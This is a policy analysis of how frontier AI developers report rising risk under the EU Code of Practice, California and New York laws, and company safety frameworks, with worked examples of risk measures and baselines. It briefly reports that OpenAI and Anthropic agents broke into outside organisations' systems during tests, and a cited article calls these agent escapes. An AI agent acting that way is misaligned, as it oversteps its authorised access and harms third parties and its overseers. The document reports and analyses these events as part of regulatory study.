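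The phrase "material increase" appears in an appendix to the Code. A developer can avoid some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which is either an older model or one whose Model Report the AI Office has received. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, but the developer may disregard minor capability gains that cause no material increase in systemic risk. The developer therefore has to name a baseline, while California's deception clause doesn't specify one. Neither text specifies how large an increase must be to count as material.

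### How long the developer has

An update requires a full new risk assessment, although the developer can keep the parts of the old one that still apply. It also requires a changelog that explains what changed and why. If the developer plans to change the model, it must finish the update before the changed version goes on the market. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for an update.

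Once the company has approved the update internally, it has five business days to give the AI Office access to the updated report. It may take up to 15 more business days to provide that access in order to get a model to market sooner, if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company promptly supplies an interim report with the justification.

The only fixed deadline for an unplanned update therefore runs from the date the company's own managers approve it. Suppose the biology test finishes on 1 March, the reassessment takes eight weeks and the managers take another two to approve the update. The AI Office might learn of the result in mid-May, and the developer could defend each step as reasonable. To avoid this delay, a drafter could require a brief notice within days and let the full report follow.

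A signatory must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to resources haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk. Regular updates should catch slow changes that never clearly undermine the report's original argument. A company could fairly object that they also take safety staff away from other work to write reports with little new in them.

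### Monitoring and incident reports

The Code also requires developers to look for grounds to update. Throughout a model's life, a developer must run lighter tests at points it has set in advance, such as after a certain time or when more users get access. After release, it must gather information to help it decide whether the Model Report needs an update, for example from user feedback, rewards for people who find flaws, and public forums. It must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The developer normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. An outsider may therefore find a problem first, and the developer will struggle to claim that it didn't know.

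Serious incidents have their own reports and much firmer deadlines, which vary with the harm:

| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

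The time limit starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, or suspects with reasonable likelihood that it was. The developer must send further reports at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final one within 60 days after that. A power cut has a shorter deadline than a death, perhaps because a regulator can do more to limit the damage from a failing grid. The developer must also report stolen weights even if nobody gets hurt, which SB 53 doesn't require.

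An incident report doesn't replace an update to the Model Report. If a company's model breaks into another firm's servers, the company has five days to report the breach, and then a "reasonable" time to explain in the update why it still considers the model's risk acceptable.

### When one claim out of three fails

Suppose a developer's justification about biological weapons risk rests on three claims: the model's laboratory advice contains too many errors for a beginner to succeed, a filter blocks dangerous requests, and staff find and ban people who keep trying. A new test shows that beginners can succeed with the model's advice. Whether this materially undermines the whole justification depends on how the developer connected the claims.

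Some safety arguments fail if any one of their claims stops being true. For example, a developer might argue that a weak filter is good enough because experts don't need the model and beginners can't use its advice. Once beginners can use the advice, the filter has to stop them, and it is too weak to do that. The argument then fails, and the developer must update its report.

In other arguments, each claim describes a separate barrier. Suppose there are three barriers, one of them the model's errors, and each independently stops nine in ten attempts. One attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. If the model's errors no longer stop anyone, one in 100 gets through. If the developer set its limit at one in 50, the risk is still acceptable, but the safety margin has shrunk from twentyfold to twofold. The developer should still update its report if it justified the release with a tenfold margin.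 It may be able to argue that a twofold margin is enough, but it has to make that argument to the AI Office.

Barriers also tend to fail together. A more capable model might give the same help through a series of harmless-looking questions, so the filter would now stop only half of all attempts. One attempt in 20 would then get through, well over the limit, even though the test covered only the model's errors.

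To check whether a failed claim materially undermines the justification for a release, a developer can remove the claim, see whether other claims relied on it, and ask whether the remaining claims would have justified the release with the margin the developer stated. If they wouldn't, the justification has been materially undermined. A developer that had listed "a beginner succeeds in a test" among its conditions could skip this check, because that condition has been met.

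The main advantage of the EU's approach is that the check works without figures like these, which few developers have. Two experts who disagree about whether a risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million may still agree that a claim about the model is false. The approach also covers an assessment that was wrong from the start. METR suspected this of Anthropic's February claim about automated research.

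Its main weakness is that vague wording protects the developer, as it would under the FRONTIER Act's rule on inaccurate statements. A single test could disprove a claim that a filter blocks at least 99% of the requests in a test set, but hardly any result would disprove a claim that "layered safeguards provide robust protection".

The Code tries to prevent this by requiring a detailed justification, measurable tiers and all the relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The AI Office could therefore object that a vague report was already inadequate when the developer filed it. But someone has to read the report and object, and the Code lets the developer release the model once it has submitted the report, without waiting for approval.

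A failed justification is also an imperfect sign of increased risk. Better evaluation methods can undermine a justification even if the model is no more dangerous than before. If a model is far below its next tier, its risk could also rise tenfold without undermining the justification. The regulator might then learn of the increase only from the next six-monthly report, if at all.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

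The AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Article 101 of the act sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission began with information requests, which it had sent to more than 30 AI companies by 26 August, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, which gives the date as 29 August, describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their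 training data, so most of the requests probably concerned copyright and transparency rather than catastrophic risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests in the summer. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission also wants to know how the companies have changed their risk assessments since the incidents. That is close to asking whether they have met the duty to update.

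The companies may have a defence, because the act has exemptions for research and the incidents happened during testing. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament complain that the current rules don't cover research, testing or development. The Commission disagrees. Punto Informatico quotes one of its officials as saying that it won't apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

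This dispute may matter less for the duty to update. A model still in early testing usually has no Model Report to update, but an incident with an unreleased model is also a ground for updating the report on a similar model already on sale. The AI Office could ask for that update without claiming authority over the test. This wouldn't work if the unreleased model were far more capable than anything the company sells.

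The AI Office may struggle to check many justifications closely. It has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). That would help especially with vague reports, because the regulator could look for the dangerous capability directly.

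In December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. These cases have therefore not yet produced a ruling on what "materially undermined" means.

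## Reporting triggers in company safety frameworks

A developer's own safety framework may also commit it to disclosing a danger that turns out to be greater than it thought. A framework describes which dangers the company tests for, what it does when it finds one, and what it tells outsiders. California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, but lets them decide most of its contents. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, company frameworks helped shape rules including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The frameworks share a weakness with the statutes, because their triggers depend on words such as "significantly" and "material", which the companies rarely define.

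### Anthropic's Risk Reports and the updates between them

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework whose current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Its main disclosure is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The report covers every publicly released model and some that only the company's staff use. For each threat, Anthropic gives its evidence about what the models can do, describes its safeguards and assesses the residual risk. It also explains whether the benefits justify that risk.

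A Risk Report describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. The report published on 14 August 2026 covered the period to 15 July. If Anthropic waits the full six months to publish the next one, the public might not read about a risk that rose on 16 July until mid-February 2027, seven months later.

Anthropic promises a separate analysis between reports in two cases:

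- when it publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public;
- within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of every model it has analysed in public.

Under the policy, Anthropic publishes the analysis but doesn't have to send it to a named regulator. Both triggers depend on the company's own determination. A New York developer's 72 hours can start while an internal review is still under way, but Anthropic's 30 days start only when the review concludes, and the policy sets no time limit on the review.

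The trigger for public releases depends on a model's capability, not on its safeguards. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. If Anthropic had analysed and released the well-protected Fable 5 first, and Mythos 5 a month later, the trigger wouldn't have applied to Mythos 5, because it was no more capable than Fable 5. A drafter concerned with residual risk would want the trigger to apply, since the safeguards are the only difference between the two products.

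The thresholds in Anthropic's policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi calls this omission odd but grants the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own. If an internal model became much better at breaking into computer systems, Anthropic would have to produce an early analysis only if it judged that this also raised the risk from misalignment or automated research.

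### How the comparison changed during 2026

In February, under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic compared a newly released model with those in "the most recent Risk Report". Under version 3.4, it compares a new release with every model whose risks it has analysed in any public document, including a system card.

Suppose "significantly" meant ten points on an agreed capability scale. A Risk Report in February covers model A, which scores 50. In April the company releases model B, which scores 62, and analyses it in a system card. In June it releases model C, which scores 66. Under version 3.0, the company compares C with A and must publish an analysis because C scores 16 points higher. Under version 3.4, it compares C with B and does not have to publish one because the difference is only four points.

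The newer rule stops small steps from accumulating unnoticed forever. If the company publishes nothing about C before releasing model D at 73, it must compare D with B, a gap of 11 points. But if it has published even a brief analysis of C, the comparison is with C and the gap is only seven. The policy doesn't specify how thorough an analysis must be to raise the baseline. A company could therefore go from 50 to 80 in small steps, publishing a few paragraphs about each, and never have to explain the significance of the whole rise between Risk Reports.

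The rule for internal models also became narrower. In February, Anthropic had to publish a discussion within 30 days if it determined that an internal model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, including the risk from biological weapons. In Version 3.4, the rule covers only risks from misalignment and automated research. The change can reasonably be defended because a company has few employees and knows who they are, while its public product may have millions of users, but this argument is weaker if someone steals the model.

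In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) says only that version 3.3 (May 2026) "refines our approach" to these updates, though it takes a paragraph to explain an April clarification to the automated-research threshold. Readers would have to compare the versions and guess why the reporting trigger changed.

### What can wait for the next report

The developer in the opening case, with its worrying biology result, would not have to report early under Anthropic's policy, because it isn't releasing a model and biological risk isn't among the risks that trigger early reporting for models in internal use. It would describe the result in its next Risk Report.

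Anthropic can also usually wait until a later Risk Report to report changes to safeguards. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, the company promises either to keep its practice in line with that description or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations (generally via subsequent Risk Reports)". It also says it should make a strong attempt to ensure that ongoing changes don't significantly increase the risk, but it doesn't extend this to temporary changes or say how long a change can last before it stops being temporary.

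Anthropic's policy sets no separate deadline for correcting a Risk Report that turns out to be wrong. Anthropic published its February Risk Report, which has a section on biology classifiers, while contractor traffic was running without them. The lapse lasted until April 2026, and Anthropic disclosed it only in August, which was still within the policy's timetable. An EU developer in the same position would at least have to consider whether the discovery had undermined its Model Report.

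The policy has a separate procedure for failures to follow it. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously. If the company finds that the report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify its board and "may" tell the public.

Anthropic's policy also doesn't use California's definition of catastrophic risk. In a footnote, the company says the term refers to the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and that it addresses statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. An accident that killed 60 people could be catastrophic under SB 53 but fall far short of the policy's definition. The company can therefore honestly report a "low" catastrophic risk in one document and a higher one in another.

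According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode has criticized this separation, objecting that the compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, Anthropic's most specific promises about internal models are only in the voluntary document, not in the one California enforces.

### A threshold that investors heard about first

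Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a numerical test. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automated research. "Dramatically" means that progress doubles in speed, so one year brings as much as two years would at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, so effective scale grows ninefold. Two such years bring 81-fold growth, so a company that achieves this in one year has doubled its rate.

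The doubling must hold relative to both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration. Either what the company observes or what it expects can meet the threshold.

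Even with a numerical threshold, the result was close enough to dispute. Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). METR, which had access to the unredacted version, calculated that the report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not crossed it.

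METR's two conclusions are compatible because Anthropic designed the threshold as an early warning, so a model can cross it while the risk stays low. A duty that treated every crossing as a material increase in risk would have required a report here regardless of the safeguards.

Anthropic next addressed the threshold in the prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public. In an amendment of 2 November, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it said that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. In a further amendment the next day, it said that it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, since the system card concerns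 one model and the prospectus concerns the company's research as a whole.

This exposes a gap in the policy. The early-analysis triggers apply to a model that is newly released or in internal use. They don't cover a determination about future models and the overall pace of research, so the policy apparently let Anthropic wait for its next Risk Report, which could have come as late as February. Investors got the news sooner because a company selling shares in the United States has to tell them about material risks. A developer that wasn't selling shares would not have had this obligation.

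On 5 November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against the policy, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). But McCandlish's promise set no firm deadline, and the prospectus doesn't indicate which future models the company had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

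### Who can check the reports

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors. At least 200 employees receive the report without redactions. The public version may omit trade secrets and information that could help someone cause harm, but Anthropic must acknowledge each omission.

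Anthropic has to commission a full outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the report's redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions. The trust can also demand a review, but it hadn't done so for the August report when thezvi wrote about it. METR's reviews therefore went beyond what was required. The November determination should make a full review mandatory for a heavily redacted report if Anthropic concludes that a model the report covers is past the threshold.

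Outside review has already affected the text. METR (2026) published its review of the February report in two versions, the second of which accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. That review came out on 8 May, and the review of the August report took almost twelve weeks, until 5 November. Where a review is compulsory, Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. A regulator who relied on outside reviewers to notice an increase in risk would have to allow for such delays.

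Redactions make such reviews hard for anyone else to check. According to Zinner, METR thought the public version of the August report understated the acceleration, and forecasts for future models were among the material METR couldn't share. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could show competitors how to go faster. The second reason is serious, and it means the public will find the evidence hardest to examine when disclosing it in detail would add to the risk.

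### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorted dangerous abilities into two levels. A model was "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. Severe harm meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, far above California's thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. A High model needed adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needed them during development as well. The framework covered cybersecurity, which Anthropic's thresholds leave out, along with biological and chemical weapons and AI that improves itself.

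OpenAI promised to publish its test results and the reasons for its decision with each major release. It also promised to reassess an existing model if a significant change in its deployment, such as a new fine-tuning option or the release of its weights, meant that the earlier reports no longer reasonably applied. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a substantial modification uses the same examples. Reassessments were internal, however, and the promise to publish applied only to major releases. Neither promise clearly covered an unexpected test result on an unchanged model.

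One provision did require OpenAI to announce a change that could raise risk. If a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might relax its own requirements, but it would first have to acknowledge the change publicly. It also undertook to confirm that the overall risk of severe harm wouldn't meaningfully increase.

Google DeepMind comes closer to a risk-based trigger. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without precautions. If a model reaches one and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to overall public safety, the company aims to share information with appropriate government authorities where that would help the development of safe AI. The wording doesn't limit this to new releases, so it could cover a model released months earlier.

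Suppose the biology result in the opening case put a Google DeepMind model over a critical capability level. As long as its classifiers blocked dangerous requests, the company could say the risk was mitigated and tell no one. If a bypass then spread among users, the risk would no longer be mitigated, even though the model hadn't changed, and the commitment could apply. This trigger handles failing safeguards better than the other companies' triggers do. But "aims to" is a weak promise, "material" is undefined, and the company has no deadline and judges for itself whether its safeguards are good enough.

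Meta first published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025 and later replaced it with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Under the 2025 framework, Meta assessed whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of a list of catastrophic scenarios. This is a strict test of marginal risk, because a model that doubled an attacker's chances of success might still not be the only way to carry out the attack. If a model met the test and Meta couldn't reduce the risk, it would stop development. At a lower level of risk, it would not release the model. These findings determined what Meta would do with the model, but they didn't by themselves entitle a regulator to be told.

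xAI put numbers on its limits. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons, and to lie in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a public test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Anyone with the test questions can check such a limit, which nobody can do with "significantly".

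But the biology figure measures how often the model refuses, not how useful its answers are. A new model could answer 2% of the questions, as the old one did, and pass even if its instructions worked where the old model's failed. A model that went from answering 1% to answering 4% would also pass, although it answered four times as many dangerous requests. The limits also governed whether xAI could deploy a model, but crossing one didn't oblige the company to inform anyone. xAI instead committed to contacting law enforcement if it learned of an imminent threat of a significantly harmful event.

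### Why the companies keep the wording loose

In 2025, SaferAI, a French research organisation, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had defined in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, and without such a figure a company can't say how large an increase would be too large.

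The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, acknowledges in its review of the frameworks that deciding when uplift is "significant" is a matter of judgement. Two companies with the same threshold could therefore run the same laboratory study, find that a model helped beginners complete 30% more of the steps, and disagree about whether the model had crossed it.

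Anthropic has defended flexible wording, partly because of its experience with numerical triggers in earlier policies. Under the 2024 version, the company had to make a comprehensive assessment whenever a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. Anthropic had lengthened that interval from three months because the shorter one led its teams to run frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. It also dropped a requirement for a sixfold safety buffer between a model and the next threshold, because nobody could yet predict confidently how large the buffer should be.

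It also argues that tests fixed in advance may miss new dangers or trigger too early, and that its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Anthropic's revisions to the automated-research threshold support this argument. Anthropic reworded the threshold in April because readers could take "doubling the rate of progress" to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and again in July to exclude a case in which AI speeds up research but overall progress stays constant or slows. In the July changelog, Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

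Another reason is competition. According to GovAI, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic dropped this unconditional commitment in version 3.0, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This may be a good reason not to promise a pause, but it is a much weaker reason to be vague about disclosure, since a company can tell a regulator that its risk has doubled and keep working.

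The old numerical limits also made lapses easier to detect than the newer wording does. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late, and that the tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that neither lapse had done much harm, and it was probably right. But anyone who knew the dates could have caught the late evaluation. If the company wrongly decided that a new internal model's risks did not "significantly exceed" the old ones, an outsider would need its unredacted evidence to object, and might still fail to show that the difference was significant.

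## Choosing the baseline and the measure of risk

To judge whether a risk has risen significantly, people first have to agree on what to measure and which earlier level to compare it with. Depending on which reasonable choices they make, the same new test result can show that a model's risk has nearly tripled or that it hasn't changed.

### The proposal to limit risk directly

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, proposed that developers and regulators define how much risk is too much. Company policies at the time based their limits on what a model could do, whereas a risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of a harm. One example is a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. If both numbers were specified, the rule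 would also define a reportable increase. They also suggested that a company that crosses a risk threshold might have to notify its board or its regulator.

A risk threshold set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. It can also express the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, so that a company doesn't spend most of its safety budget on the smaller danger. The main objection, which Koessler and her co-authors accept, is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably yet. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between developers, who understand the models, and governments, which hold the intelligence about possible attackers. A risk threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and her co-authors therefore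 recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

Companies have mostly adopted the capability thresholds without the risk thresholds behind them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that risk thresholds are the most directly linked to effects on society but are hard to implement. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, and many of these frameworks didn't explicitly link capabilities to real-world impact. A month later, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* still recommended that companies define the maximum risk they will accept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that frameworks also define risk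 tiers differently.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to the proposal because it requires estimates of probability and severity. Ziosi and colleagues note that it accepts a single word, a matrix entry such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. A regulator could calculate an increase only from the numerical ranges.

### Three measures

Suppose a developer has a list of scenarios. Scenario 1 has a probability p₁ of happening in a given year and would kill s₁ people, scenario 2 has a probability p₂ and would kill s₂, and so on.

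**Expected harm** multiplies each probability by its severity and adds up the results:

Expected harm = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + … + (pₙ × sₙ)

**Exceedance probability** is the chance of at least one event in the year that kills more than a stated number of people, N. The developer keeps only the k scenarios that would kill more than N. If these are independent of one another:

Exceedance probability = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

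For rare events this is almost the same as adding the k probabilities together.

**A severity curve** repeats that calculation for every value of N. Engineers plot it as an F/N diagram, with the number of deaths, N, along the bottom and the yearly frequency of events that exceed it, F, up the side:

F(N) = the sum of the probabilities of all scenarios that would kill more than N people

For rare events, the exceedance probability is the height of this curve at one point, and the expected harm is the area under it. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators who limit the risk of deaths use several pairs of likelihood and severity more often than a single pair.

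Here is an invented example. A developer's model has two scenarios. Scenario A, a biological attack, has a probability of 1 in 10,000 per year and would kill 10,000 people. Scenario B, a cyberattack, has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and would kill 100. A new evaluation then leads the developer to triple its estimate for A. (Take the tripling as given; deriving it from a test score is a separate problem.)

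| Measure | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 1.1 | 3.1 | 182% |
| Chance of an event with more than 50 deaths | 0.11% | 0.13% | 18% |
| Chance of an event with more than 1,000 deaths | 0.01% | 0.03% | 200% |

If the law required a report whenever risk rose by at least 20%, the developer would have to report this finding under two of these measures but not the other. The cyberattack accounts for most of the chance of more than 50 deaths because it is ten times as likely as the biological attack, but the biological attack accounts for most of the expected deaths because it is a hundred times as deadly. If the evaluation had instead tripled the estimated probability of the cyberattack, expected deaths would have risen by only 18%, from 1.1 to 1.3, while the chance of more than 50 deaths would have nearly tripled, from 0.11% to 0.31%.

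California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. If "materially increased catastrophic risk" means a higher chance of such an event, the risk in the original example rises by 18%. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, where severe harm started at thousands of deaths, the risk in the same example would triple.

### What each measure hides

Expected harm doesn't show how deaths are distributed. An expected 1.1 deaths per year could describe a product that kills about one person every year, or one that almost certainly kills nobody this year but might kill 10,000. A lower risk in one scenario can also offset a higher risk in another. If the developer in the example cuts the probability of the biological attack by a tenth while the probability of the cyberattack doubles, expected deaths stay at 1.1 per year, but the chance of an event with more than 50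 deaths nearly doubles.

A single extreme scenario can also dominate the total. Suppose the developer adds a pandemic that has a 1 in 10 million chance of happening each year and would kill 100 million people. That adds ten expected deaths per year, so tripling the probability of the smaller biological attack now raises the total from 11.1 to 13.1, or 18%. Whether the developer has to report its finding then depends on a guess about the pandemic's probability and death toll, which nobody can check well.

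Exceedance probability doesn't reflect how severe an event is once it passes the threshold. If better malware raised the cyberattack's death toll from 100 to 10,000, the chance of more than 50 deaths would stay at 0.11%, although expected deaths would rise tenfold. The measure also excludes events below the threshold, so a model could cause any number of events with 40 deaths each without affecting it.

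A severity curve loses less information, but it doesn't always show whether risk has increased overall. Suppose the biological attack becomes three times as likely and the cyberattack half as likely. The probability of at least 50 deaths falls from 0.11% to 0.08%, while the probability of at least 1,000 rises. Somebody has to decide whether this counts as an increase. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. A curve drawn as a single line has the same problem unless the developer shows a range around it.

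A reasonable compromise is to pick a few points on the curve, such as the chances of more than 50, 1,000 and 100,000 deaths, and require a report if any of them rises enough. This would catch the tripling of either scenario in the example. But developers would have to estimate more numbers, and each extra estimate would add another chance of an error triggering a report.

A drafter also has to decide which scenarios the measure should include. Koessler and colleagues describe how the US rules for rocket launches replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which hardly changed the total. Pooling matters much more for a duty based on percentage increases, because when one hazard triples, the pooled risk rises by a much smaller percentage. A developer that would rather not report therefore has a reason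 to pool as many scenarios as it can.

A measure of risk also needs a time period. Aviation regulators count risk per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. For AI, a year would fit companies' business cycle, but someone who starts work on a biological weapon today may need several years to finish it. A measure that counts only deaths within 12 months would miss most of the harm that today's model contributes to.

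Koessler and her co-authors also argue for stating an increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Using absolute terms removes some of the disagreement in the example. The new evaluation adds 2 in 10,000 to the estimated chance of an event with more than 50 deaths and to that of one with more than 1,000, although the relative increases are 18% and 200%. Some disagreement remains, because an extra 2 in 10,000 chance of 60 deaths is much less serious than the same extra chance of 10,000 deaths.

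### Comparing with an earlier level

The simplest baseline is the developer's last published report. It reflects what the public and the regulator currently believe, so a rise above it is new information for them. Its weakness is that small increases can accumulate. Suppose the law requires a report when risk rises by 20%, and the developer's estimate rises by 15% in each of five successive assessments. In the invented figures below, the risk at release is 100.

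| Assessment | Risk | Rise since previous report | Rise since first release | Rise since last notice to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 132 | 15% | 32% | 32% (notice) |
| 3 | 152 | 15% | 52% | 15% |
| 4 | 175 | 15% | 75% | 32% (notice) |
| 5 | 201 | 15% | 101% | 15% |

The risk doubles without ever rising more than 20% above the level in the previous report. With an assessment every six months, the doubling would take two and a half years. Anthropic's current rule for new models could miss the same kind of gradual increase.

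Comparing the risk with its level at first release catches the rise at the second assessment, but misses a later rise that only reverses an earlier fall. If new safeguards cut the risk from 100 to 40 and a bypass later brings it back to 100, the risk has risen by 150% since the last report but is unchanged since release. This baseline also resets with each new model. A company that replaces its model every few months could start each successor at a slightly higher level of risk, and the comparison would miss the total increase.

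The baseline in the last column of the table avoids most of these problems. It moves up only when the developer notifies the regulator, so the regulator's figure can never be more than 20% too low without triggering a new notice. It should move down whenever the developer publishes a lower estimate, so that a bypass still counts as an increase. It should also carry over from each model to its successor. This requires only estimates that the developer was already making.

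A third option is to measure risk from a fixed historical date. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic at that time used a 2023 baseline when it assessed a model's risk before safeguards. If every developer used the same date, a regulator could compare them and see the total increase in risk since that date. The Forum objects that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others continue with weaker safeguards. Like the competitive argument against promising a pause, this objection is a much stronger argument against a limit on deployment than against a duty to report.

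The Forum's other objection, that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, applies to both. If laboratory equipment gets cheaper, the risk of a biological attack rises above its 2023 level even if no developer has done anything. The comparison also gets harder each year, since fewer people can say with confidence what an attacker could have done with the tools of 2023.

### The dispute over marginal risk

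The remaining baseline is a world that already contains rivals' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls this a "post-AI" baseline and contrasts it with a "pre-AI" baseline, which excludes modern AI systems. It finds that developers don't consistently specify which one they use. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, allowed the company to adjust its security levels for a model whose capabilities weren't meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security.

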